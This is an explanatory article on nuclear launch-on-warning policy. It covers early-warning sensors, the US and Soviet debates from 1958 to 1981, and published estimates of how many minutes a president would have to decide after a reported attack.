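# Launch on warning: how short decision time makes nuclear false alarms more dangerous

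## What does it mean to launch on warning?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an enemy attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. The United States and Russia both keep land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes of an order, and both countries' war plans include options for launching them on warning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). The Union, an American advocacy group, opposes the practice. A country can instead ride out an attack, waiting until the warheads have landed and then retaliating with whatever weapons survive.

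### Missiles, submarines and bombers

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket. Its engines burn for a few minutes, then its warhead coasts through space and falls on a target thousands of kilometres away. The flight between Russia and the United States takes about half an hour. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) works the same way but is sometimes launched much closer to its target. Heavy bombers are far slower and carry bombs or cruise missiles. The United States has all three. It deploys 400 Minuteman III ICBMs with one warhead each, in silos run from bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, and it has 14 missile submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

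Launch on warning mainly concerns ICBMs in silos, because silos can't move and a sufficiently accurate warhead can destroy them, while submarines at sea are very hard to find. By the early 1980s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy perhaps 90 percent of US ICBMs in a first strike, an attack meant to wipe out the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981) reported this belief to Congress, along with doubts about it. Neither side had ever flown its missiles over the North Pole, so unmapped variations in gravity might throw them off course, and the first explosions over a missile field would disable warheads arriving just behind them. US intelligence agencies thought these problems were too small to save the silos.

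Unlike either kind of missile, a bomber can take off on warning, fly towards the target and turn round if the warning proves false. An earlier edition of the *Defense Primer* (2023) noted that commanders could also launch bombers in a crisis to protect them, then recall them if the crisis passed. Nobody can recall or redirect a ballistic missile in flight, and the Union of Concerned Scientists adds that US and Russian missiles carry no self-destruct mechanism. Commanders can therefore send up bombers on warning as a precaution, without starting a nuclear war as they would by launching missiles. American officials saw this difference as early as 1960, when a planning study for the National Security Council expressed doubt that US doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the word of a warning system alone. The study is among the declassified documents collected by the National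 Security Archive (2019).

### How sensors detect an attack

Infrared sensors in space can detect a rocket engine's hot exhaust against the Earth below. The main American satellites for this job belong to the Space-Based Infrared System. According to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), six of them are in geostationary orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and watch the same region all the time. Others follow long elliptical orbits. The satellites can scan large territories or focus on a small area, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*.

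The heat signal largely disappears once the engines stop. Ground-based radars track the missile or its warheads later, once they rise above the radar's horizon. The radars send out radio pulses and time the echoes, and successive echoes show where the objects are going. The United States has such radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, among other places.

Military planners want both infrared and radar evidence because different things can fool each type of sensor. Solar glare can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. A passing satellite returns an echo but has no hot exhaust. The US military calls this requirement for both kinds of evidence "dual phenomenology". *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 rulebook that shows how US Strategic Command, which is in charge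 of American nuclear forces, organised the work. Operators had to detect an event against background noise, decide whether it threatened the United States or its allies, and notify the command centres.

According to the rulebook, operators could adjust how readily the system reported an event, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Its rules for regional missile warning, where flight times are short, accepted more false reports in exchange for speed. For warning of a nuclear attack on North America, the rules called for reports that were unambiguous as well as timely.

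Those two aims conflict, because waiting for the radars uses up minutes. Agreement between sensors also doesn't prove that an attack is under way. A Cold War study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, also in the National Security Archive's collection, called the chance of two different warning systems raising matching false alarms at the same time "infinitesimal". That would be reasonable if the systems were fully independent. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that errors that appear independent can share a hidden cause. One such cause would be a fault in a computer that handles data from both satellites and radars.

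### Three moments to answer an attack

A government that believes it is under attack can respond at three points. They are easiest to see in order of time:

| Stage of the attack | What leaders have to go on | Response | Soviet term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in flight, none landed | Sensor reports | Launch on warning | *vstrechnyy udar* |
| First warheads landed, more on the way | Sensor reports and nuclear explosions | Launch while the attack continues | *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* |
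| Attack over | Explosions and the damage done | Retaliation after riding out the attack | *otvetnyy udar* |

Leaders gain certainty but lose missiles as they move down the table. The Soviet terms come from notes by Gennady Khromov, translated by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). Khromov worked for decades in the Soviet commission that oversaw the arms industry. By his account, Soviet planners treated riding out an attack as their main option, partly because it gave leaders more time. Launching during an attack was harder to arrange because missiles had to fly through the effects of nearby nuclear explosions. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union spent heavily on electronics and missile bodies that could withstand those effects.

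Translation has blurred these categories. Western writers have often rendered *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as "launch on warning", although Khromov's definition requires that some warheads have already exploded. A reader of such a translation would wrongly think the plan was to fire before any explosions.

A government might also strike pre-emptively, before the enemy has fired anything, because intelligence suggests that an attack is coming. Strategists call such intelligence strategic warning, and a report of missiles already in flight tactical warning. The Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Terminology* notes that some deterrence theorists extend "launch on warning" to cover pre-emption too. Most writers outside the military use the phrase only for a launch that follows tactical warning.

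### Launch on warning and launch under attack

American officials generally avoid the phrase "launch on warning" when they describe their own plans, and speak instead of "launch under attack". During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, defined both terms as a launch after an attack is detected but before the first warhead arrives, even though "launch under attack" sounds as if bombs have already gone off. When they added that term to their dictionary of military terms around 1979, they specified that the launch would come after tactical warning and "prior to first impact".

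Some analysts still distinguish launch on warning from launch under attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses "launch on warning" when reports from one family of sensors, either satellites or radars, are enough to put the decision before leaders, and "launch under attack" when both families must report. Requiring both screens out more false alarms but leaves leaders less time, since the second report takes longer to arrive. The paper assumes that the United States and Russia would each require both families of sensors in calm periods but only one in a crisis. If that is right, the check is weakest when leaders are most inclined to believe a warning.

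Alan Phillips, a physician who wrote for the Canadian network, thought the distinction too uncertain to rely on. He argued that commanders who lost contact with the satellites or the radars for a while would be under great pressure to act on whatever the other system reported.

The US State Department publicly describes launch under attack as relying on confirmation from "multiple, independent sensors" and on a judgement of what the attacker intends. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the idea of confirmation misleading, because nobody can be sure of a nuclear attack until there are nuclear explosions. The objection is fair. A warning confirmed by a second sensor can still be false, although this is much less likely than with an unconfirmed one.

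### Readiness, options and policy

People who argue about launch on warning often mean different things by it. Some mean the condition of the missiles, others what is in the war plans, and others what the government intends to do.

An alert missile is one that a country keeps armed and ready to launch within minutes of an order. *America's Strategic Deterrent*, a survey by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes ICBMs as the most promptly responsive American nuclear force because they are constantly ready. Critics call this condition "hair-trigger alert", a phrase that the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes conveys a subjective judgement about risk. Keeping missiles on alert does not by itself commit a country to firing them early. The United States also keeps submarine missiles on high alert, but there is little pressure to fire them on warning because an attacker cannot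 target the submarines.

A launch-on-warning option is a prepared plan to fire before impact, with targets chosen and procedures rehearsed. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the missiles are on alert because of these plans, so it wants the plans changed as well as the missiles taken off alert.

Policy concerns whether leaders count on using the option. In 1970 Harold Brown, later the US defence secretary, favoured being able to launch on "unambiguous" warning without necessarily endorsing a doctrine of doing so. President Ronald Reagan signed a directive in 1981 that made a similar distinction. Under it, the United States was not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", though it had to be ready to send off its recallable bombers, and it was to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what it would do. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false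 alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that the Soviet command system made a true launch on warning technically possible, but that its procedures let leaders wait for confirmed explosions.

So an American official who says the country does not rely on launch on warning and a critic who says the country is set up for it may both be right. The critic can also point out that keeping the option open requires officers to assess a warning and brief the president fast enough to allow a launch before impact, even if the president then decides to wait.

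Governments also change these arrangements. In testimony to the US Congress, Gebara (2026) described a Chinese shift towards launch on warning. The Pentagon is reviewing its nuclear strategy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

### Inadvertent, accidental and unauthorised launch

A false alarm is a report of attack from the warning system when no attack is under way. If leaders believe it and order a missile launch, the launch is inadvertent, even though the order is genuine and the people who carry it out are doing their jobs. Barrett and his co-authors define an inadvertent launch as one in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires in what it takes to be a counter-attack.

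In an accidental launch, equipment fails and fires a missile that nobody meant to launch. An unauthorised launch is deliberate but ordered by people with no right to do so, such as officers with access to launch codes or outsiders who have broken into the command network. A cyberattack could cause an unauthorised launch by sending a false launch order, or an inadvertent one by planting a false report of incoming missiles.

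Writers label these launches differently. The Union of Concerned Scientists uses "mistaken launch" for what Barrett and his co-authors call inadvertent, and Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, uses "accidental" for a launch that follows a false alarm. Each kind of launch needs different remedies. Codes, locks and rules requiring two people to act together can stop a rogue officer, and better engineering can stop a short circuit from firing a missile. These measures can't prevent an inadvertent launch, because the president has given a valid order and the safeguards are designed to let valid orders through.

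### The argument in brief

Critics argue that a few minutes is not enough time to confirm whether a warning is real, so a country prepared to launch that quickly risks starting a nuclear war by mistake. They consider this risk unnecessary for the United States because its submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate once the facts were clear.

Defenders reply that an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has much less reason to attack. Medalia listed the fear of a launch on warning among the things that would make a first strike uncertain. Defenders also think critics exaggerate the danger. The George W. Bush administration took this view in its 2002 review of nuclear policy, which rejected the "hair trigger" label and pointed to rigorous safeguards.

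## Why did American planners want the option, and which officials opposed it?

American planners feared losing their missiles on the ground, so they wanted the option to launch them before an attack could destroy them. Many of the officials who opposed the idea accepted that logic but thought it demanded too much of the warning system and the president. The debate was mostly secret, but the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has since published 34 documents from 1958 to 1981 that record much of it.

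### Why silos became a worry

At first, strengthening the silos seemed to be enough protection. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, turned down an Air Force plan for warning satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. This argument became weaker once engineers worked out how to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target.

If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo, it uses up two single-warhead missiles for every missile it destroys, but one missile carrying ten warheads can destroy five silos. A defender that puts several warheads on each of its own missiles also makes each silo a more valuable target. According to an interview recorded by WGBH, Boston's public broadcaster, Paul Nitze, a hawkish former deputy defence secretary, used charts to argue that a Soviet attacker would need two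 warheads to destroy a Minuteman missile carrying three. The speaker in the interview complained that people who made this argument ignored the hundreds of missiles on American submarines.

Officials disagreed about how soon the silos would be in danger. In 1971 the Defense Department expected the danger by the mid-1970s, while the intelligence agencies did not expect it until later in the decade. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983), an article in Scientific American, argued that even then people were exaggerating the threat.

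Most of the remedies required building something. The Congressional Research Service (1981) reviewed nine proposals, including moving the new MX missile around a large set of shelters, defending it with interceptors and carrying it on aircraft. Launching on warning required no new shelters, interceptors or aircraft. Harold Brown, then president of Caltech and a member of the US arms control delegation, predicted in 1970 that the United States could achieve it "relatively easily" by the middle of the decade.

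### The case for the option

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised the White House on science, told President Eisenhower in June 1959 that sensors that spotted Soviet missiles as they took off would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before Soviet warheads destroyed them. He doubted the value of anti-missile defences and saw more promise in warning.

By 1968 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs, worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the Minuteman fields, so that any missile launched would fly into the blast and radiation. This "pindown" attack could hold the missiles in their silos until Soviet ICBMs arrived to destroy them. The command's planners thought "fire on warning" was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", probably because it would weaken the president's control. They expected the political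 objections to fade as warning systems improved. They also saw that a faster launch would require changes to safety rules, crew checklists and the way Washington reached a decision.

Wiesner and the Air Force planners focused on saving missiles once an attack had begun. By 1970 supporters were putting more weight on preventing the attack. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, argued that the Soviets would see that the United States could get its Minutemen "off the ground in time", and that this might deter them from striking first. Brown thought the capability would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. In 1975 Carl Builder and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, recommended developing the capability so that no adversary would dare assume the missiles would still be in their silos.

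This argument holds even if the United States neither promises nor intends to launch. A first strike against silos makes sense only if it destroys nearly all the missiles in them. An attacker who sees even a modest chance that the missiles will already have been launched has to consider that it could end up using its best missiles on empty silos while a thousand Minutemen fly toward its own territory. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, told colleagues in 1975 that the Minuteman force alone could cause 80 million Soviet casualties.

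The threat to launch on warning has to be believable. A president who would never do it can still bluff, but the bluff works only if crews and commanders are visibly able to launch, and they would be just as able to during a false alarm. Supporters could reply that a real attack would look much more convincing than a false one, because different kinds of sensor would detect hundreds of missiles, so a president might launch in the first case and wait in the second. That is plausible, but it makes everyone's safety depend on the quality of the warning.

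Supporters of the capability weren't sure how much to tell Moscow about it. Builder's group advised against making retaliation depend on launch on warning, and against declaring the policy openly, because critics would attack it as dangerous. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to leave the Soviets uncertain. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage "if we appear irrational to the Soviets in this regard". The Air Force wanted to demonstrate the capability by launching a Minuteman from a test site in California in response to data from a warning satellite, but Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defence secretary, cancelled the launch.

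Speed also had an offensive purpose. American planners had long wanted to hit Soviet bomber bases and missile sites before the Soviets could use the weapons there. In the early 1960s the Air Force assigned some 600 of these "time-urgent" targets to Minuteman missiles. The National Security Archive's editors attribute prompt launch to this planning as well as to the fear that an attack would destroy the silos.

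### Could anyone trust the warning?

The 1960 planning study that doubted whether the United States would fire missiles it couldn't recall also doubted that the radars then under construction, or their successors, would give early warning with high confidence. The study judged it "essential" to avoid launching such missiles on a false warning.

McNamara's record on launch on warning is mixed. In November 1961 he assured Senator John Stennis that fifteen minutes' warning would be enough to assess the information, confer with the president, send the order, and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. But when General Bernard Schriever cited launch on warning as a reason to build the warning satellites, a witness recalled, McNamara was "furious". He said the United States would never do it while he was secretary and Kennedy was president, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman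 missiles so that enough would survive. The witness told this story years later, so the exact words may not be reliable. McNamara's aide Alain Enthoven was less troubled by the idea, and in 1967 he listed "launch-on-warning tactics" among the things a Soviet attacker would have to worry about.

In 1969 launch on warning gained support from opponents of missile defence. The Nixon administration wanted to protect the silos with interceptors, and critics in Congress, apparently including Senator Albert Gore Sr., proposed launching on warning instead. The White House wanted to dismiss this as "dangerous and irresponsible". Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, gave Kissinger figures to use with newspaper columnists. Half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar were false. This radar bounced radio signals between the upper atmosphere and the ground, and detected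 a launch when a missile disturbed them.

Lynn also reported that a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year, which would have been a great improvement and explains why some people thought the idea workable. Even so, a government that relied on the satellite alone could expect to have to decide whether to launch about ten times a decade with no attack under way. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, made a similar judgement that year. According to *‘Launch On Warning’*, an article in Science for the People, he considered the tactic "technically viable" but feared what would happen after a false alarm, or after a small or accidental Soviet attack.

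In 1970 Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the arms control talks, asked the Soviets whether governments should plan to fire "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from warning systems. Smith conceded that Soviet doubts about American intentions, which Kissinger and Scowcroft later wanted to preserve, had "some deterrent value" and might help him bargain. But he thought it more dangerous for Moscow to misunderstand US policy, so he quoted to the Soviets Defence Secretary Melvin Laird's stated hope that no administration would adopt such a strategy.

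Nitze, also on the delegation, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. But he worried more than most about the silos, and he thought the United States might "be forced" into it if they seemed even theoretically vulnerable. He saw two alternatives, which were to acquire its own first-strike capability or to give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. K. Wayne Smith, another White House analyst, feared that launch on warning would encourage either side to act rashly in a crisis.

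Fred Iklé, who headed the US arms control agency, told the December 1975 meeting that a launch-on-warning posture was "accident prone". Kissinger replied that the government could ensure that missiles were never launched without presidential authority. That would guard against an unauthorised launch but not an inadvertent one.

### A president with minutes to decide

Some critics thought that even with better sensors, no president should have to decide so quickly whether to launch. Officials had noticed the shortage of time as early as 1958, when Britain asked for an agreed procedure for deciding on nuclear retaliation. Robert Fearey of the State Department concluded that if sensors detected an incoming Soviet attack, there "might be time" to consult the British about whether the warning was accurate and whether to respond.

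The fullest internal criticism came twenty years later, in Russell Murray's *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force* (1978). Murray was an assistant secretary of defence, and the study he sent to Brown, by then defence secretary, included a paper on launch under attack. The analysts agreed that a credible capability might create "great uncertainty" among Soviet leaders, but did not think it could replace efforts to make the missiles safer. The president and every potential successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide very quickly. If communications with the president failed, launch authority would have to pass almost at once to a properly briefed survivor, which raised constitutional questions. The analysts accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but thought "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy,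 have to do so".

This objection applies even if the warning is true. The president could still respond with bombers and submarines, but a plan that depends on immediate launch pressures him to ignore those options. Leon Sloss, who directed a Pentagon review of nuclear targeting around the same time, warned against forcing a "use or lose" choice on a president who had alternatives.

William Odom, an Army officer on the White House national security staff, wrote in *History of the Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine* (1980) that the vulnerability of the country's leaders was more critical than that of its ICBMs. He added that Brown's "obsession" with the missiles had always perplexed him. In 1981 a Pentagon review judged that a launch under attack was unlikely to succeed because the command system was so vulnerable.

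### How the option entered the war plan

The missiles, satellites and training needed to launch on warning were in place before the government had decided what it wanted them for. By the time of Murray's study, crews had been rehearsing for years. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later a leading critic of launch on warning, recalled practising it "a hundred times".

Brown decided to develop a formal option anyway. His instructions, in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (1978), called for an option that used only ICBMs. He described it as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and not a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. He wanted several versions, to show how much less damage the planners could do to Soviet targets if they had to kill fewer people. The option was to be ready in 1981 or 1982 and to stay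 out of the war plan until it fitted properly with the plan's other options.

The planners put a Minuteman-only option into the war plan that took effect on 1 October 1979. A week later Odom asked Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to get the option withdrawn. In *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), a White House memo, Odom argued that the warning system was too poor for the government to know whether its ICBMs were under attack. He was more troubled by the high probability that the Soviets would attack and disable the warning system.

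Odom also objected to the targets. Sloss's review had recommended a broad set of military and command targets, but the option in the plan was aimed at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military sites. Odom couldn't see what hitting them would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response". If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first wave would destroy many American warheads in the second. He also worried that the option would leak. The government's stated policy was to keep a nuclear war from escalating, and the news would look like an admission that the United States was strategically inferior.

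The physicist Richard Garwin gave another reason for doubting that either side could usefully strike silos in retaliation. In a television interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987), he said that Soviet leaders who had struck first would certainly have made their remaining missiles ready to launch under attack. American ICBMs would take 30 minutes to arrive, and submarine missiles perhaps ten or fifteen, so the Soviet missiles would have left their silos by then. His argument suggests that Odom was right about the targets. It is compatible with an article Garwin published in the winter of 1979–80, which presented launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence, because the threat of retaliation can deter an attacker even if no silos would be destroyed.

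Odom's memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. Within weeks, a false alarm at the North American air defence command showed that his concern about warning had a practical basis, although other sensors helped to expose the mistake. The option remained, and the Strategic Air Command later persuaded Brown that missiles alone could not meet the plan's objectives. During the 1980s, planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarines.

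### What Carter and Reagan ordered

Carter's directive on nuclear strategy, PD-59, had one sentence on launch on warning. The United States would continue not to rely on it, but planners would prepare the option, especially for ICBMs that a Soviet first strike could destroy. In *Nuclear Employment PD*, Odom and Welch (1980) sent Brzezinski the final text and recommended that he forward it for the president's signature. Odom had written the original draft. By his account, his colleagues made few changes, mainly adding a section on pre-planned options. The sentence on launch on warning is in that section. Odom had tried to remove the option from the war plan, but he recommended the directive that authorised it.

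Reagan replaced PD-59 with NSDD 13, which the Reagan Library's *NSDD-13* (2011) file list dates to 19 October 1981. The new directive, the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, kept Carter's policy of not relying on launch on warning and added the word "irrevocable" to allow for bombers. It replaced Carter's explicit instruction to prepare a launch-on-warning option for the ICBMs with a new requirement to keep Moscow uncertain. The National Security Archive's editors think the directive appeared to rule out firing ICBMs on warning, but not the launch-under-attack option already in the war plan. The practical difference was small, since the Joint Chiefs defined that option as a launch before the first impact.

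By then the argument had become public. Iklé attacked launch on warning in the Washington Post in June 1980, before joining the Reagan administration. Steinbruner (1984), in *Launch under Attack*, argued that the pressure to adopt it was a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. On that view, a faster launch would not remove the vulnerability that makes leaders want it.

Brown's interim measure outlasted the Cold War. Its defenders now use the case Perez and Brown made in 1970 to argue against taking missiles off alert. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that the option is valuable more for deterrence than for saving missiles, because the Russian president cannot know whether he would "strike empty silos".

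## Where do the minutes go between detection and launch?

The first warheads from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the American missile fields, and a launch on warning has to happen before they arrive. Detecting and checking the attack takes up the start of that half hour, and sending the order and firing the missiles takes up the end. The president has the time in between to decide. Published estimates of that time range from zero to more than twenty minutes, mainly because they assume different attacks and use different start and end points.

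### From the satellite to the president

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, contains one of the most detailed public timetables. It divides the American process into steps and estimates how long each would take.

Her timetable begins when a missile leaves its silo and a satellite detects the heat of its engine. Within about 30 seconds, the system reports that a launch may have happened. Over the next minute and a half, computers work out where the missile came from and which way it is heading. In another half-minute, they label it a threat or dismiss it.

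The reports go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. Its staff call the sensor sites to ask whether the operators see the same thing. They also check whether the object is one of the thousands already in orbit, whether the sun is unusually active, and whether intelligence officers know of a planned missile test.

Then they wait for radar confirmation, which comes three to seven minutes after the system has labelled the launch a threat. A missile on a low, flat path takes longer to come into view. This wait is the longest step before the president is involved.

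Officers confer in the meantime. In Marsh's day, the duty officers at any of four command posts could call a missile display conference to compare their information. If the sensor sites confirmed the launch, the NORAD commander called a threat assessment conference, which added senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could start preparing bombers for take-off. The commander then stated high or low confidence in the warning. High confidence required evidence from more than one type of sensor and led to a missile attack conference, which brought in the president, though nobody had called one by 1985.

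The lower conferences filtered out nearly everything. In 1983 NORAD held 3,294 routine conferences and another 255 to evaluate possible threats, and none of them led to a threat assessment conference. Six of those had been held in the previous six years, all between 1978 and 1980. The filtering also added little time, at least on paper, because Marsh expected each conference to take a minute or two and the first ones to run while the radars were still searching.

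The escalating series of conferences still existed in 2019, when the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, studied the process at the request of Congress. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, reported that many conferences ended without involving the president. Officials had rewritten the scripts for the senior conferences to sound less like an interrogation and more like a conversation. The study also objected to the usual picture of the process as a straight line to launch, because a president can ask for more information, go back over the options or decline to act. In a large missile attack, however, every extra question uses up some of the same half hour.

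### From the president to the missile

The president may be asleep when the warning comes. The Japan Times (2017) described an officer fetching the briefcase of nuclear launch materials at 3 a.m. and rushing to wake the president with news of 100 incoming missiles. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, former Minuteman officer Bruce Blair set out the steps that must follow. Officials connect the president to the top nuclear advisers, and somebody explains the options and their consequences. If the president chooses one, officers confirm that the order is genuine, format it and transmit it to the launch crews, who decode it, check it again and launch.

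People disagree about how long the crews need. The McDonnell Douglas study in the National Security Archive's collection allowed them 11 minutes, plus another four to decode messages and transmit the command. This surprised its analysts, because the rule had once been six minutes. The Air Force had lengthened the interval so that no crew would try to launch before all the others had finished their preparations. Blair told the archive's editors that the 11-minute figure was wrong and that launching a Minuteman took three minutes at most. He thought it might have been the standard in the late 1960s.

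Both figures could be right for their time. The longer one was a rule for keeping crews synchronized, and Blair's describes how fast they could work without it. The missiles themselves added little delay. In 1962 the Air Force secretary told President Kennedy that the first twenty Minutemen, once on normal alert, could all be launched in thirty seconds. Blair's figure also fits better with later estimates. Marsh allowed three minutes if everything went well, but thought six minutes was more realistic because people who received a real launch order would be shocked and might not believe it.

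In 1975, the RAND group led by Carl Builder gave a third figure, estimating that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. This is consistent with Blair's figure because it also includes the time for the order to reach the crews and the missile to climb. An order that reaches the crews three minutes before impact may be too late, because an explosion at the silo can still destroy a missile that has just left it.

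### Two minute budgets

Marsh worked through two attacks. In one, Soviet ICBMs take 30 minutes to arrive. In the other, a submarine about a thousand miles offshore fires missiles that take 12 minutes.

| Step | ICBM attack (minutes) | SLBM attack close to shore (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection, with launch point and direction | 2 | 2 |
| System labels the launch a threat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
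| Radar confirms it | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| NORAD commander gives an assessment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crews receive the order and launch | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| **Left for reaching and briefing the president, and for deciding** | **14 to 21** | **0 to 3** |

The times in the ICBM column depend heavily on how long the launch procedure takes. Using McDonnell Douglas's figure of 15 minutes instead of Marsh's three to six would leave the president only five to nine minutes. Using RAND's figure of seven minutes would leave 13 to 17.

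In the SLBM column, waiting for the radar can use up all the available time. Marsh may have been slightly too pessimistic here, since she wrote elsewhere in the thesis that coastal radars would detect submarine missiles two to five minutes after launch. That could leave the president as much as six minutes if everything else went quickly. But she also assumed that communications would keep working until the missiles landed, and found that a launch from 500 miles offshore would leave no time to decide.

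Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, also give ranges, which they took from an earlier study of "clean and informed decision time". For an ICBM attack on the United States, their most likely value was about 20 minutes if leaders acted on one family of sensors and 15 if they waited for both, so waiting for the second takes about five minutes. For a submarine attack, the corresponding values were about three minutes and zero. These are judgements about a process that nobody has carried out during a real attack.

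### Why the president's share is usually said to be smaller

Most published figures are well below Marsh's 14 to 21 minutes. Blair told The Japan Times that a president facing an ICBM attack would have at most 10 minutes, and in a Princeton Alumni Weekly *Q&A* he said roughly six. A Nuclear Threat Initiative issue brief put the maximum at 12. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options.

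Much of the gap probably arises because the authors count different tasks. Marsh's remainder includes waking the president, getting advisers on the line and explaining the options. If those tasks took six minutes, the low end of her range would fall to eight minutes, close to Blair's figures. Lewis's estimate would require a slower warning process, a longer briefing or a slower launch. That is possible, but the estimate describes a bad case better than it describes the normal allowance for an ICBM attack.

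The Nuclear Threat Initiative brief also gives launch times of two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. Only the ICBM time affects the deadline, because submarines at sea can launch later.

The 1981 Pentagon review of the command system reached a grimmer result because it set the deadline at the first attacks on American command posts and communications. In one scenario, those attacks came 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time, even though American forces were already on high alert.

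Soviet submarine missiles of the mid-1970s weren't accurate enough to threaten silos, but if they destroyed the means of ordering a launch, the ICBMs might sit undamaged for another twenty minutes with nobody able to send them a valid order. The Reagan administration spent heavily on the command system partly to fix this problem, so the 3.5-minute finding describes a severe case in 1981 rather than the standard American decision time.

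### Russia gets its warning later

In 2006 Podvig compared how much warning each side would get in a range of possible attacks. If Russia attacked the American ICBM fields, both satellites and radars would usually have detected the missiles 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. If the United States attacked Moscow, Russia might get its first warning only about 20 minutes before impact, and confirmation from a second source only 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10.

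Geography accounts for much of the difference. The northern American radars are far forward of the missile fields, so they can detect warheads early in their flight, while Russian radars are much closer to the targets they protect. Submarines widen the gap, because American ones could fire from close to Russia and their missiles would arrive in 15 minutes or less. In 2006, Russia had no submarines stationed near the American coast, and its submarine missiles would have needed about 25 minutes. Russian early-warning satellites also couldn't detect launches from the Pacific at the time.

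Podvig's comparison is a little uneven, since he assumed that the Russian missiles were aimed at silos in Montana and the American ones at Moscow. A Russian attack on Washington might give American leaders less warning than one on Montana. But the radars would be in the same places whichever targets he chose, and Barrett and his co-authors also estimated that Russia would have less time. For an ICBM attack detected by both types of sensor, their most likely figure was 11 minutes for Russia and about 15 for the United States.

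Russia can save some time later in the sequence. American intelligence told President Carter that as many as 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could go from their normal state to ready for launch in about three minutes. According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), the Russian warning system raises the threat level automatically, and an operator who disagrees can object through a separate channel. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase terminal, and permission to launch requires codes from at least two of them. Newer equipment can send orders directly to the missile launchers.

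Podvig thought Russian leaders would have little or no time to deliberate unless they already expected an attack. The Soviet military seems to have planned around this by assuming that an attack would come only during a crisis. The military would use the crisis to disperse mobile missiles and submarines and move leaders into protected command posts. Podvig concluded that Russian forces do not rely on launch on warning in normal times, although nothing would physically stop leaders from trying it.

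Russia has since built new radars and begun replacing its satellites, so the 2006 figures may understate its warning time, though it is hard to tell by how much. Ryabikhin, a former Soviet Air Force officer, wrote that satellites detect a launch only about a minute before the radars do. That might be right for a submarine missile fired close to a radar, but it doesn't fit Podvig's timelines, in which an American ICBM flies for many minutes before any Russian radar can detect it. Working satellites should give Russia considerably more than a minute's extra notice of an ICBM attack, though its leaders would still have to wait for the radars to confirm it.

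### Is the window getting shorter?

Chambers and colleagues warned in 2019 that advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons might shorten the time for a decision. An ICBM fired from Russia at Montana takes about half an hour to arrive, as it did in the 1960s. New weapons can shorten that time for a decision only if they arrive sooner or the warning system detects or confirms them later.

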